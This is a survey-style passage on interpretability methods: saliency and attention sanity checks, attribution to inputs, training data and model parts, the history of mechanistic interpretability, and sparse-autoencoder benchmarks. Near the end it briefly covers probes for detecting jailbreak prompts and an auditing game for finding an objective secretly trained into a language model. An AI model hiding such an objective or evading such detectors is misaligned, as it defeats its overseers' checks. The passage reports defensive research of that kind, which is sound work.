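Barez and colleagues write that debates about attention echo earlier ones about saliency maps, and the reference lists offer some support for the idea that researchers learned the same lesson separately for each method. Jain and Wallace published four months after Adebayo and colleagues and did not cite them, and neither did Wiegreffe and Pinter. But researchers had been presenting attention as explanation since at least 2015, before the randomisation test existed, so the use of attention and the use of saliency maps as explanations developed in parallel.

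The test would not have helped much with attention. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model and checked whether the explanation changed. Attention weights come from inside the network, so randomising it would usually change them, and attention would probably have passed. The open question was whether the weights controlled the output. Jain and Wallace tested this by randomising the attention weights and checking whether the output changed.

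In 2019, Ying and colleagues cited Adebayo and colleagues' criticism as a reason not to rely on gradients, and added a problem specific to graphs. A link is either present or absent, so a gradient that is very large over a tiny interval can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the link. They also objected that a graph network gives a link the same attention weight for every prediction, although the link may matter for only one. Their planted answers gave graph research a numerical test from the start, which saliency maps had lacked. But they used the earlier criticism as a warning about rival methods, and none of their main experiments checked whether GNNExplainer's own output changed when the network's weights were random.

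Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues soon ran that kind of check in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020). They cited both Adebayo and colleagues and Jain and Wallace, and said that tests on images and text had inspired theirs. They shuffled a growing share of the training labels and measured whether explanations got worse as the network did. Attention performed poorly, although they tried only one way of turning it into scores. Integrated gradients was among the best methods despite its trouble with outlines in images, so a method's performance on one kind of data is evidently a poor guide to its performance on another.

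Researchers were not working in complete isolation. Ying and Marinka Zitnik, who both helped create GNNExplainer, each worked on one of the later benchmarks that exposed problems with the original tests. But people repeatedly accepted the same kind of evidence at the start. A dog's outline, the word "waste" and a known mutagenic group all look like good explanations because they match what people know about the data, but a model may have used something else.

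Early researchers also rarely specified what result would count against a method. Jain and Wallace had to supply conditions for attention themselves, and Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected one of them. GNNExplainer had a precise objective, to preserve the network's prediction, but its accuracy score measured how well the explanation matched a planted shape. Most of the tests also worked on only one kind of data or model, since planting house shapes requires a graph and swapping attention weights requires an attention mechanism. Randomisation can be used more widely. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied it to text, and researchers have since run similar checks on sparse autoencoders.

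Chaszczewicz proposes developing and testing each method for a particular task, and treating explanations without guarantees for that task as black boxes themselves. This would help users, but it could also divide research further, because evidence from one task would be of little use in judging methods for another. Task-specific testing also doesn't guarantee clear answers. She describes two studies of explanations for detecting card fraud that used the same group of experts. One found that explanations helped, but the other, after a slight change in the set-up, found no significant difference.

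### The same methods in 2025 and 2026

The randomisation test has become a routine check. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 checklist includes it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier designed to show which patches it uses. Randomising the classifier's weights changed its maps a great deal. The researchers take this to suggest that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test cannot establish that.

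Attention is also still used as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and gives each sentence in the case a weight. It cites both sides of the 2019 dispute and adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention can be one explanation among several. The researchers then remove the sentences with the highest weights and check whether the predictions change. This improves on a heat map alone because the test could disprove the claim that those sentences matter.

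For graphs, *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) offers 50,000 small molecules and seven tasks with known explanations. In some cases, no part of the molecule matters more than the rest, so a method that always highlights something will sometimes be wrong. Older tests with planted explanations had no such cases, which a common accuracy measure can't score.

GNNExplainer performed poorly in a recent test. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained three kinds of neural network to distinguish random graphs generated in different ways. In one task, the two types of graph are easy to tell apart without AI, because only one type has a few nodes with very many links.

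The networks classified the graphs perfectly, but the features that GNNExplainer ranked as important varied with the kind of network, its settings and even the random seed. These features often didn't match those expected from graph theory.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov sensibly conclude that users should treat these importance scores with caution, but the variation doesn't by itself show that GNNExplainer misdescribed any network. The features they gave the networks overlap, since a node with many links also tends to score highly on other measures of connection. A new seed can therefore produce a network that relies on a different feature and is still always right. The expectation from graph theory, like a planted house, describes the data rather than the network. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one fixed network would show how much of the variation comes from the explainer, and removing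 a feature from that network's input would show whether the network needed it.

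## Attribution to inputs, training data and model parts as one problem

SHAP, saliency maps and GNNExplainer all score parts of the input. Other methods score training examples or parts of the model itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that these three kinds of attribution use the same techniques and differ mainly in perspective. If so, a solution found in one literature should help the other two. There is much less evidence that the shared techniques would also help a bank with three lists of scores for Alice learn how the lists relate.

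### Three literatures

Explainable AI researchers developed feature attribution to find out what drove a model's decision. Data attribution has an older origin in statistics. By the early 1980s, statisticians were deleting observations one at a time and refitting the regression line to find any that could shift it. In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted a related technique, influence functions, to modern AI models. People now use data attribution to find mislabelled examples and to decide what a vendor's data is worth. For component attribution, mechanistic interpretability researchers drew on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step.

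Each area also has its own alternatives to attribution. Researchers can compare feature attribution with readable models, data attribution with other ways of choosing a small training set, and component attribution with pruning, which removes parts to shrink a network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view that the three areas have done well separately and should stay separate. They accept that such comparisons are easier within each area, but think a combined view reveals connections that are hard to see within one area.

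### The same subtraction

The simplest method in each literature removes something and measures how much the output changes:

- Input feature i: φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)
- Training example j: ψⱼ = f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x)
- Model part k: γₖ = f(x) − f(x with part k switched off)

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, and f₋ⱼ is the model after retraining without example j. Removing a part is called ablation.

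To illustrate what the scores mean, take the model y = wx, fitted to two points, (1, 1) and (1, 3). The best fit is w = 2, so the model predicts 4 at x = 2. Suppose the model splits this weight between two parallel units, which multiply the input by 0.5 and 1.5, and adds their outputs.

| What is removed | New prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The input (set to 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Training point (1, 1) | 6 | −2 |
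| Training point (1, 3) | 2 | 2 |
| Unit with weight 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unit with weight 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

Every row uses the same subtraction but compares the prediction with a different output. The input's score compares it with the output when the input is zero. The training points' scores compare it with the output of a model fitted to one point, and they add up to 0, not to the prediction of 4. The units' scores add up to 4 only because the units work in parallel. If they formed a chain, one multiplying by 0.5 and the next by 4, removing either would remove the whole prediction, so the scores would add up to 8.

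Some other ways of scoring training data do add up to the prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses a formula for linear regression that writes the prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels. Without its penalty on large weights, the formula gives the points in this example scores of 1 and 3. Shapley values give them 0 and 4, if a model with no training data predicts zero. The second point therefore scores 2, 3 or 4, each correct under its own definition. The scores of 1 and 3 match the units' scores only by coincidence. If the two units had a weight of 1 each, they would score 2 and 2, and the points' scores would stay the same.

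Removing an input or a model part requires a replacement value, while removing a training example does not, because a dataset without it is still a dataset. Researchers may set a model part to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. The last option is the basis of activation patching. Researchers run the model on the original input and on an altered one, then repeat the altered run with one part's original value restored and measure how much of the original output returns. If the altered input is x = 1, the output falls from 4 to 2, and restoring the units one at a time brings back 0.5 and 1.5, whereas zeroing them gave 1 and 3. The choice of baseline, on which feature attribution methods differ, therefore matters for model parts too. It does not arise for deleted training data, where the bigger problem is that retraining a network with a different random seed can change the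 result.

### Gradients and linear models

Removing inputs, training examples or model parts one at a time is slow, and for training data it means retraining the model after each removal. Researchers in all three areas adopted the same two shortcuts.

| Technique | Inputs | Training data | Model parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Ablation, activation patching |
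| Gradients | Plain gradient, integrated gradients | Influence functions, TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

For a prediction f(x), influence functions estimate the effect of deleting example j as:

ψⱼ ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lⱼ

Here n is the number of training examples, Lⱼ is the model's loss (its error) on example j, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's weights. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. From right to left, ∇Lⱼ describes how example j's loss changes with the weights, H⁻¹ converts this into a change in the weights, and ∇f(x) converts that into a change in the prediction.

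For the two training points, the formula gives −1 and 1, half the true values of −2 and 2. The formula is an approximation for small changes in how much an example counts, and deleting one of two points is a large change. With 1,000 points, all at x = 1, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small. The derivation also requires a strictly convex loss, with a single lowest point, which neural networks rarely have.

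Attribution patching makes a similar approximation for model parts. It multiplies the change in a part's value by the slope of the output with respect to that value, so researchers can score every part from two forward runs and one backward run. In the small model, this gives exactly 1 and 3 for zeroing the units, and Gradient × Input gives exactly 4 for the input. Both are exact because the prediction is linear in the input and in the units' outputs. The same kind of approximation is off by half for the training data because the fitted weight is not linear in how much each training point counts.

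Datamodels apply LIME's procedure to training examples, and COAR applies it to model parts. The mathematics carries over easily, but datamodels need much more compute because each sample requires a new training run, while LIME and COAR need only one run of the model per sample.

### What has passed between the literatures

Shapley values are the clearest case of a method moving from one area to another. Ghorbani and Zou applied them to training examples in 2019 and to neurons in 2020. Other parallels in Zhang and colleagues' account are looser. Researchers in all three areas average over random noise or repeated runs to make their scores more stable, and they also add up effects along a path. Integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline to the input, and TracIn follows the model's weights through training. Both were inspired by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but the resemblance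 doesn't show that researchers in one area borrowed from another.

Zhang and colleagues treat the gaps in their own, much larger table as research ideas. For instance, nobody had scored model parts with the Hessian or with game-theoretic rules other than Shapley's. Researchers do learn masks that hide inputs or model parts, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that learning a mask over training data is worthwhile, because it would have to be learned along with a model that does not exist yet.

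Integrated gradients, first used on inputs, also works on model parts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares gradient methods on a benchmark for finding the parts of language models that matter for tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Integrated gradients with ten steps averaged 0.47, where higher is better, and tripling the steps did not improve the score. Gradient × Input averaged 0.15. Someone who had used Gradient × Input only on inputs could not have predicted its poor result on model parts, so a method still needs testing when it is transferred from one to the other.

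Zhang and colleagues consider heavy computation, inconsistent scores and difficult evaluation common to all three kinds of attribution. The number of possible subsets grows exponentially, whether they contain words, training examples or neurons. Random sampling and arbitrary settings make scores vary between runs. Researchers rarely have a known right answer to check against, so they fall back on removal tests or practical tasks such as finding mislabelled data. Zhang and colleagues also call human judgement a gold standard in some cases, which is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

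Han and colleagues showed that eight feature attribution methods all approximate the model around one input. Zhang and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is that something similar might unify the methods for training data and model parts, but they offer no proof.

### A shared definition of cause

Mothilal and colleagues tried to connect feature attribution with counterfactual explanations through a definition rather than a technique. They used actual causality, a formal account of what caused a particular event. For a feature with value a and a model output y, it turns their distinction between necessary and sufficient features into two quantities:

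- Necessity: α = Pr(the value a is a cause of y, given that the feature is a and the output is y)
- Sufficiency: β = Pr(the output is y, if someone sets the feature to a)

Both probabilities range over possible values of the other features.

One of their examples is a model that outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. For the input (1, 1), LIME and SHAP score x₁ well above x₂ because its coefficient is larger. But lowering x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 is enough to reverse the decision. Someone who wanted a different outcome and ignored x₂ because of its low score would miss one way to get it.

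They then measured both properties on 200 test cases from each of three datasets. For necessity, they let a counterfactual method change only one highly ranked feature. For sufficiency, they froze that feature and let the method change everything else. On German Credit, changing any one of the top three features reversed fewer than half of the decisions, and often fewer than 30%. Changing the other 17 features worked almost every time, but that test changed 17 features instead of one. Freezing a top feature had almost no effect on how often the method could reverse a decision.

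The last result fits the theory poorly, because the theory links LIME and SHAP to sufficiency, yet their top features were mostly not sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often they changed in counterfactuals. On German Credit, the scores from DiCE, one of their two counterfactual methods, had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP. Agreement was better on LendingClub, where one feature, the lender's grade for the loan, dominated. The shared definition let them measure how the methods differ, and the differences were large.

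### One algorithm, three objects

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' paper and applies a single algorithm to inputs, training data and model parts. The algorithm searches for interactions, where removing several things together has a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The two training points interact because a model fitted to the first alone predicts 2 and one fitted to the second alone predicts 6, but one fitted to both predicts 4 rather than their sum, 8.

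ProxySPEX removes many random subsets of items and records the outputs. It then trains a set of decision trees to predict the output from which items are missing, and extracts the most important combinations from the trees. This works well when large interactions come with smaller ones among the same items, which Butler and colleagues found is usually the case in language models. When applied to inputs, ProxySPEX predicted the effect of new removals roughly 15% to 25% better than a method that only adds up separate scores.

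For model parts, the ProxySPEX paper studied how Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B answers history questions, focusing on its attention heads, which are units that move information between words. Using ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than using the additive method. For training data, the paper studied an image classifier and found both near-duplicates, which add little to each other, and images of different classes that together determined the boundary between classes. The evidence on training data is thinner because it consists mostly of examples.

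Accounting for interactions between inputs can change an explanation a great deal. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the trolley problem with an obvious right answer, which GPT-4o mini gave only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" hardly helped. SPEX, the predecessor of ProxySPEX, identified a combination of "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", and replacing all four words nearly eliminated the errors.

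They do not always justify the extra computation, however. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a simpler additive method to find five heads that Llama needs for mathematics. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, the method did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations over 96 heads. ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments, so this comparison does not show ProxySPEX at its best.

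Butler and colleagues used different models and tasks to study training data and attention heads, so their results can't show how the influential words, training examples and heads behind one prediction are related. Their 2026 article lists unifying these three perspectives as an open question.

### Scoring one object's effect on another

The small regression shows why three lists of scores don't settle that question. Suppose the two units start training at −0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, always adjusts them by the same amount, so they end at 0.5 and 1.5. Without the second training point, they would end at 0 and 1. That point added 0.5 to each unit, even though one unit's score is three times the other's. This isn't in the table of scores, so a researcher has to find it by measuring a training point's effect on a unit instead of on the prediction.

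In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) do this for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. Chen and colleagues replace the prediction in the influence formula with a measure of how well a head continues such patterns, and they restrict the calculation to that head's own weights. Much of the most influential training text was repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX code and even strings of gibberish.

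They checked these scores by retraining small language models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data in the period when the heads form, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Random samples had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all cases, so the chosen samples affected when the heads formed more than whether they did. The method also misses indirect effects. An induction head depends on an earlier head that tracks the previous word, so a sample that helps the earlier head also helps the induction head, but the sample's score leaves this out. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the approach from single parts to a simple model of how several SAE features together predict whether a language model refuses a request.

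Bacha and George combine data and feature attribution by scoring the pixels of a training image by their effect on the prediction for another image. In one experiment, they added a red square to every training photograph of a sheep but to none of a cow. The classifier learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without a square as cows. When they applied GradCAM to one of these errors, it highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the square, which was not in the image. The combined method found influential training images of sheep and highlighted the squares in them.

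Their numerical test took only one further training step, though they describe it as retraining. A step on the highest-scoring 10% of a training image's pixels reduced the error on the test image more than a step on randomly kept pixels did. The advantage was clear until they kept 70% of the pixels.

Tracing a concept to training data can also be more useful than tracing a single output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, note that influence functions often pick training examples that only share words with the test case. They instead measured each example's effect on a direction in the model's activity that represents a trait such as "evil". Half of each training set was harmless and half was harmful, such as bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the trait. In tests on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the method did this better than ordinary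 influence functions on all four datasets. A much cruder score, which measures only how far an example's activity points in the trait's direction, was 20 times faster to compute and often nearly as good.

The choice of target can matter more than the technique. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of attribution to find which internal features of a language model mattered for its next word and which mattered for the score that a probe gives to an internal concept. Removing the features that mattered for the word changed it in 92% to 100% of cases but barely changed the concept score. Removing those that mattered for the concept lowered its score but mostly left the word unchanged. The features found for one target were therefore nearly useless for explaining the other.

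These methods connect two objects at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that connects its outputs to input words, concepts and training data. Training with hidden words teaches the model to represent a missing word, so removing an input no longer creates a case unlike any in its training. The concepts feed into the output by addition, so their contributions and a remainder add up to it exactly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The link to training data looks weaker because the paper describes retrieving training data similar to the output. A similar passage, like a past applicant who resembles Alice, may have had little effect on the model.

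## Mechanistic interpretability and earlier research on model internals

Methods that score a model's parts belong to a larger body of research on what happens inside neural networks. Two communities did most of this research on language models, and for several years they had little contact. One came from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The other, which called its work mechanistic interpretability, grew out of research on image models and concern about the dangers of AI. Both studied the same kind of model, often with similar techniques, so a difference in subject matter can't explain their lack of contact.

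### Two communities and one word

NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. Their workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and a leading NLP conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), who tell this history from the NLP side in *Mechanistic?*, write that Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers about circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together carry out a recognisable step. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which dominated research on image models and were increasingly criticised.

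That contrast made sense for image models but less sense for language models, which the circuits researchers turned to in 2021. NLP researchers used saliency maps only occasionally and were already studying neurons, attention and internal representations. The newcomers mostly came from outside NLP, and many worried that AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and some argued against academic publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. Popular tutorials often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022, so a beginner could easily miss the earlier work.

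"Mechanistic" now has at least four meanings. In the strict sense, it covers only research that establishes cause and effect inside a model, which is close to how Barez and colleagues use it. In a looser sense, it covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use it for whatever the circuits community produces, and others for all research on interpreting AI. When the word refers to a community, the label depends on who wrote a paper rather than what the paper did. For example, in his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Other researchers had applied the technique to neural networks two years before that paper.

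Complaints about rediscovery grew louder when the circuits community began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others had ignored about five years of relevant work in a paper. Another NLP researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Much of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence is social media posts like these, which show that people were annoyed but not how much work was duplicated. The activation patching case is stronger evidence because anyone can check the dates.

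Saphra and Wiegreffe also give the newcomers a lot of credit. Mechanistic interpretability brought millions in grants, a training programme for people from outside machine learning, and many keen students. It also raised some new questions. Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, while the research on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. The newcomers were also particularly interested in why one neuron responds to several unrelated things. NLP researchers might have taken up these questions by themselves, but probably more slowly and with less money.

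The two groups have since moved closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brings together researchers from AI companies, small safety organisations and universities. Barez, Saphra and colleagues describe scattered communities converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and trace the subject to 1980s work on how networks represent concepts.

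### Probing

The tool that NLP researchers accused others of reinventing is the probing classifier, or probe. To build one, researchers run a trained model on texts with known labels, for example sentences in which someone has marked every noun. They record the model's internal activity for each word at one layer, which is a long list of numbers, h. They then train the probe to predict the label from h:

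P(noun) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. If the probe does well on new sentences, that layer carries information about which words are nouns. The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers can try to push the model towards the concept by adding some of that direction to h, a method known as steering.

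A probe can succeed without showing what a model has learned, because a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. In poorly designed experiments, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A model can also contain information that it never uses. If a probe detects "unstable employment" in the activity of a model processing Alice's application, the bank knows that the model contains this information, but not whether it counted against her. NLP researchers responded with better baselines, simpler probes, and experiments that alter the information and check whether the output changes.

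### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Saphra and Wiegreffe regard SAEs, which need no labelled examples, as unsupervised probes that inherit many of the old criticisms. The mathematics, however, comes from a different and older line of work called sparse coding, which approximates each h as

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

Each column of the dictionary D is a direction, and z gives the amount of each direction in h. In 1996, Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images this way and found that the resulting patterns resembled the responses of cells in the brain's visual cortex. Researchers in signal processing worked on related problems in the same decade. NLP researchers were using sparse representations by 2018, several years before SAEs became popular for language models. SAE researchers borrowed from this earlier work openly, and an influential 2023 paper on SAEs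 from Anthropic had "dictionary learning" in its title.

Classical sparse coding searches for the best z separately for each h, while an SAE uses a trained encoder to calculate z in a single step. This takes far less computation when there are hundreds of millions of inputs, but it is also less accurate. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and h is exactly (0.6, 0.8). A simple encoder that measures the overlap between h and each direction gives 0.6 and 1, so the first direction wrongly appears to be present. A search gives 0 and 1, which reproduces h exactly. A trained encoder can learn to correct for a few overlaps like this one, but correcting for them is harder when thousands of directions are crowded into a space with far fewer dimensions.

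In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) returned to search, using an algorithm from 2009. They first tested SAEs on artificial data made from known directions. In one SAE with about 3,000 directions, replacing the encoder's values with values found by search raised the correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98. Search barely helped when an SAE had learned the wrong directions, so they also used it throughout training. This also addressed a known weakness of SAEs, which can learn quite different features from the same data if the random seed changes. On two vision and two language models, dictionaries trained with search matched each other across separate runs 17.6% better than the average for six kinds of SAE.

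An average of six is a fairly lenient comparison, and two runs can also find the same directions even if the model doesn't use them. In the artificial data, agreement between runs correlated closely with finding the true directions, but nobody knows the true directions in a real model. Barez and colleagues also say that searching separately for each input does not scale to modern language models, although Choi and colleagues ran their method on activity from such models.

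### AxBench

For a long time, nobody compared the two communities' tools on a large set of shared tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did so with 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It took the concepts from existing labels for SAE features and tested each method at two layers of each model.

The first task was to detect whether a text contains a concept. A separate language model wrote the texts, 144 per concept for training and about 72 for testing. Some test texts were deliberately difficult, using a related word in another sense. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

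In the second task, steering, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while including the concept. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

Perhaps the simplest method in the comparison was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it:

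w = mean(h with concept) − mean(h without concept)

It detects the concept by computing w · h and steers by adding a multiple of w to h. The other methods included linear probes, SAEs, prompting, fine-tuning, and ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues that learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
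| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, and SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection. Linear artificial tomography, which comes from the paper that Belinkov had criticised for ignoring earlier work, finds a direction from the differences between random pairs of examples. It was much worse than an ordinary linear probe at detection, though slightly better at steering. This is one of the few cases where the loss from neglecting an older baseline can be measured.

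The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering, which supports the old criticism that finding information in a model doesn't show how the model uses it. The detection task provides little information about the models, since a classifier that only counted the words in each text scored 0.914 without using any model's internals.

Much of the SAEs' poor performance at detection came from their labels. An automated system had written these labels from texts that activate each feature, and it tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method, but steering did not improve.

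Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer a likely reason in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They found that most SAE features either respond to a concept in the input or affect what the model writes, and few do both, so a label based on the input is a poor guide to steering. They then selected features by their effect on the output. At one layer of the larger model, SAEs then beat the other methods that edit internal activity, and at another they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score. Belinkov, who had complained about rediscovery two years earlier, was now helping to improve the other community's main tool.

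### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported on whether SAEs helped with the practical problem of detecting prompts from users who want to do harm. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on nearly as many unfamiliar ones, with new jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training). Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to ignore accidental patterns and therefore classify unfamiliar prompts more accurately.

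Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the model's activity did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999 on the same scale as AxBench's detection task. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity than on the activity itself, so the SAE had lost some relevant information.

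The SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. The linear probe also scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have shown SAEs doing better.

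Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result across 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. SAEs outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. Based on these results and AxBench, Smith and colleagues decided to make fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They kept SAEs as a tool, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

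Marks, who had used SAE features to trace circuits, replied that the DeepMind experiment tested a different idea. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because there was never a strong reason to think that relying on a few understandable concepts helps a classifier. He also thought that a linear probe used only to classify prompts should not count as interpretability, since nobody tries to understand the direction it finds. On this view, the result is bad news for interpretability as a practical tool but provides little evidence about SAEs in particular.

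Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that several failed applications had changed his mind, not this experiment alone. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than probes, but thought a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether an SAE describes a model correctly. But this hardly matters to someone who only needs to catch harmful prompts, and for them the linear probe is the better choice. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it could test on measurable tasks.

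### Comparisons in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited AxBench with better feature labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question by topic, and matched the tags to the SAE features that were active in the tagged posts. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. They also tested 100 random features with the old labels and got results much like those of Wu and colleagues, so the original finding seems reliable for those labels.

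The comparison with LoRA is biased in favor of the SAEs, however. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while AxBench tested every method on the same 500 concepts. They also took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new topics. Prompting did better on the new topics than on the old ones, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

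In a second 2026 study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues examined whether the usual tests of SAEs can detect a bad one. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or kept close to random values. These scored close to normal SAEs on how understandable their features seemed (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted changes to a model (0.73 against 0.72). Probing researchers had found much the same problem with random representations in 2018.

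Some of these baselines are only partly random. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start, which may be enough to detect a real concept. So the study gives good reason to distrust the tests, but it is weaker evidence that normal SAEs learn nothing.

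### Known and unknown concepts

AxBench shows fairly clearly that a simple linear method is good at detecting a concept, and prompting is good at steering, when the researcher already knows which concept they want and has examples of it. But these tasks leave out much of what people want from SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that the negative results all come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. The successes they cite come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as identifying what makes people click on a headline or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers. A linear probe can't be used for such tasks because it needs a label to predict. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend SAEs for exploration and probes for concepts that a researcher has already chosen.

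This distinction explains a lot, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods, such as looking at the texts a linear probe scores highest, could also uncover accidental patterns in a dataset. Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data where some features were much rarer than others. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, so they missed the features an auditor would need to find a rare flaw. Choi and colleagues found that recovery depends heavily on how many features there are and how unevenly they occur, and nobody knows which artificial setting is closest to a real model.

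Discovery can also have a common test if someone hides the thing to be found. Marks mentions an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective that other researchers had secretly trained into a language model. SAEs at first seemed especially useful in this game, but searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, turned out to be a good baseline.

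## Two explanations of one small network and the study that reconciled them

A disagreement about a model's internals is easier to settle if the model is small enough to check completely. Between 2023 and 2025, three teams studied the same kind of small network on the same mathematical task. Two gave conflicting explanations of how the network works, and the third showed that both had described parts of one structure.

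### Permutations, representations and cosets

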